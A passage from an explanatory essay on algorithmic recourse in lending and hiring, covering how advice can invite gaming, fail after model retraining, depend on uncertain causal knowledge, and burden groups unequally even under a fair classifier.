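where t is the score needed for acceptance. The reason is that accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t. If a share η is accepted, the average score can't exceed η + (1 − η) × t, and that average has to equal the chance of improvement, which is at least γ. With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, at least 90% will be accepted.

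König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets. In the three where gaming was possible and easy, both counterfactual explanations and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues produced improvement rates close to zero. In one simulation, an employer predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both methods recommended only that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, for example by making more "commits" (saved changes to code). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience. In the remaining dataset, every feature was a cause of the target, and the causal method led to improvement only about half the time because it stopped once a person reached a score of 0.5.

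These simulations assumed correct causal knowledge, which favours the method that uses the most of it. The advice was also harder to follow, since a degree takes more work than a few commits, and an applicant might reasonably prefer the easier option. König and colleagues answer that a lender that promises to honour the easier advice binds itself to wrong predictions, and that without a promise the applicant may make the effort for nothing. They accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model does something morally questionable.

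They also accept that some people need to contest a decision rather than improve. The red-car insurer overestimates the risk of one racial group, so some people in that group pay the surcharge although their real risk is below the limit. They have nothing to improve, and advising them to drive more carefully would make them compensate for the insurer's mistake.

### When the lender retrains

Lenders regularly retrain their models, and their advice to applicants can change the training data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) examines whether the updated model will still accept people who follow the advice. For example, if an employer recommends more GitHub activity, applicants can use tools that make daily commits automatically. The next model will learn that GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and it will reject the people who followed the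 advice.

Advice about a real cause can fail in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, half of all applicants have a degree. Of those with a degree, 55% are qualified, compared with 45% of those without one. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, but applicants without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The employer accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects only applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. It advises them to get a degree.

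A degree helps people qualify, but rejected applicants also score low on a hidden trait, autonomy. Of every 55 of them who get a degree, only 10 become qualified, or 18%. Suppose the employer retrains the model on 800 of the original applicants and 200 people who followed the advice. The first group includes 400 people with degrees, of whom 220 are qualified. Everyone in the second group has a degree, but only about 36 are qualified. In total, about 256 of the 600 people with degrees are qualified, or 43%, so the new model rejects everyone with a degree.

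König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that this can't happen if neither the model nor the advice uses any effects of the target, such as GitHub activity. But Nastl and Hardt's comparison of causal and non-causal features suggests that dropping those effects can make the model much less accurate. Advice restricted to causes is also safe if the hidden factors are drawn again before the person reapplies, or if the equations have a regular enough form, for example linear equations that add the hidden factors.

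The researchers then simulated what happens when rejected applicants follow the advice and the decision-maker retrains. In a simulation using real data on college students' grades, the acceptance rate of people who had followed either of the older kinds of advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice didn't change, either in this simulation or in any of the five artificial settings. The researchers had deliberately made it easier to change an effect than a cause, so the older methods always recommended gaming. The fall would be smaller where gaming is difficult or few people act on the advice.

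A lender that keeps retraining its model may never settle on one. Suppose the model gives weight to the number of credit cards a person holds, and applicants open dummy accounts in response. The lender drops the feature, applicants stop opening dummy accounts, the number of cards becomes informative again, and the lender brings it back. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for a stable model, one the lender would arrive at again if it retrained on the data that results from using it. In their simulated loan data, full retraining in each round settled when people responded weakly to the advice but not when they responded strongly. Small, gradual updates worked better. With records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, full retraining settled within a few rounds at every strength of response they tried.

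Models that accounted for people's responses also predicted better than models that ignored them, and the advantage grew as the responses got stronger. But the responses, even those of the Taiwanese clients, came from a formula that assumes everyone takes the action with the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. The study has no data on people acting on advice.

### Advice from an uncertain causal model

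All the causal methods require knowledge of what an action would do, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. A lender can still aim for a high probability of success. Suppose the applicant with savings of $25,000 is equally likely to save 20%, 30% or 40% of any extra pay. The raise she needs is then $12,500, $10,000 or about $8,300. A $10,000 raise has a two-thirds chance of success, and a $12,500 raise succeeds in all three cases. The lender can therefore ask for a larger raise to make success more likely, and it ought to tell her which trade-off it has chosen.

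If the lender knows which features affect which, but not the equations relating them, it can use the average effect on people similar to the applicant. This requires fewer assumptions but ignores some of what makes her case different, as the example of the rejected applicants and the degree shows.

A lender who gives advice without a causal model still makes causal assumptions. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera point out that advice based on a counterfactual explanation assumes that the features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. For salary and savings, a rough estimate of the saving rate is surely better than assuming it is zero.

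Even the true equations may not be enough, because a person's circumstances can change before she reapplies. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) object that existing methods treat the future applicant as the same unit with the same background factors. The applicant's U was $2,500 in the year the lender refused her. If a car repair reduces it to $1,500 the next year, a salary of $85,000 will give her savings of $27,000 and a score of 220,000, and the lender will refuse her again. Plečko and colleagues allow some hidden factors to change while others stay the same, and they show how to learn the effects of actions from records of the same people before and after they acted. Lenders could collect such records from people who reapply, though these people may differ from those who give up.

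Advice works in practice only if people follow it and following it improves their situation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) separates these two conditions but examines only the first, using language models as stand-ins for people. The study generated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants in the German credit data, keeping only plans that would reverse the decision. GPT-5 mini's responses tended to indicate more willingness to follow plans that required smaller changes, with a rank correlation of 0.50 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.61), where 1 would be a perfect match. This is an inexpensive way to screen out advice that nobody would take, but it is weak evidence about real borrowers, who would have to carry out the plan, for example by finding a better job.

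### Unequal advice from a fair classifier

A lender can treat two groups equally in its decisions and still make it much harder for one of them to reverse a refusal. von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove this with a simple example. Let X be a person's income relative to the approval threshold, so that the bank issues a credit card if X is above 0. Incomes in both groups follow a bell curve around 0, but they are twice as spread out in group 0:

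X = 2U in group 0

X = U in group 1

The bank approves half of each group. Its decisions also satisfy counterfactual fairness, because doubling or halving a number doesn't change whether it is positive. But the average rejected person in group 0 is 1.6 units below the threshold, compared with 0.8 in group 1. A person in group 0 with U = −0.5 needs 1 more unit of income to reach the threshold, but would have needed only 0.5 in group 1.

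The researchers define fair recourse at two levels. At the group level, the least effort rejected people need to reverse the decision must be the same on average in each group. At the individual level, each person must need the same effort as they would have if their protected attribute had been different. Recourse can meet the group definition without meeting the individual one. In the mismatch model of loan decisions, for instance, both groups look identical, but everyone the bank refused would have been approved in the other group and so would have needed to do nothing.

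A model that uses only features unaffected by the protected attribute guarantees that the advice is fair to individuals, as long as the attribute doesn't affect which actions are open to a person or how difficult they are. This condition is demanding because, for example, if employers discriminate against women, a woman will find it harder to follow the advice to find a better-paid job. In one simulation, restricting a model to unaffected features reduced its accuracy from 86.5% to 65.5%. Adding the true background factors restored the accuracy, but a real developer would have to estimate those factors. Although this model was perfectly fair to individuals, the gap between the groups in the average difficulty of obtaining a better decision was larger than for the ordinary model (0.58 against 0.40).

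The same researchers looked for unequal recourse in the Adult dataset, a public set of census records, using a model that predicts income without access to sex, age or nationality. They found the largest difference for an older woman from outside the United States who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The advice with the lowest recourse cost for her was to work 92 hours a week, with a cost of 67. If she had been an American man of the same age group, the advice would have been to get a professional degree and work in the private sector, with a cost of 5.5.

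The contrast is striking, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the units. The 67 is 92 minus 25, and education is counted in levels, so a professional degree counts as about as much effort as five or six extra hours of work a week. If the degree were weighted more realistically, the gap might shrink or even reverse, though the two pieces of advice would still be very different.

Averages can also leave out people whom no advice can help. Suppose all ten rejected members of one group can get approved with 4 units of effort each, while in another group two can do so with 3 units each and the other eight can't at all. Comparing average effort would suggest that the second group is better off. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) therefore also compares the share of each group for whom any feasible action exists. The paper's experiments didn't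 use this measure, because they set no strict limits on what people could change and so found recourse for everyone.

In the credit card example, changing the model isn't a good remedy, because the bank would have to approve everyone or no one to equalise the cost of recourse perfectly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest changing people's circumstances instead, and simulate a subsidy of 1.5 units for everyone in group 0 with U below −0.75. The subsidy reduces the group's average shortfall from 1.6 to about 0.9, close to the 0.8 in group 1, and changes none of the bank's decisions.

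The simple cutoff creates an unfairness of its own. A person 1.6 units below the threshold receives the subsidy and ends up only 0.1 below it, while a person 1.4 units below gets nothing and ends up much further behind than the first. A tapered subsidy would avoid this, but it would not settle who should pay.
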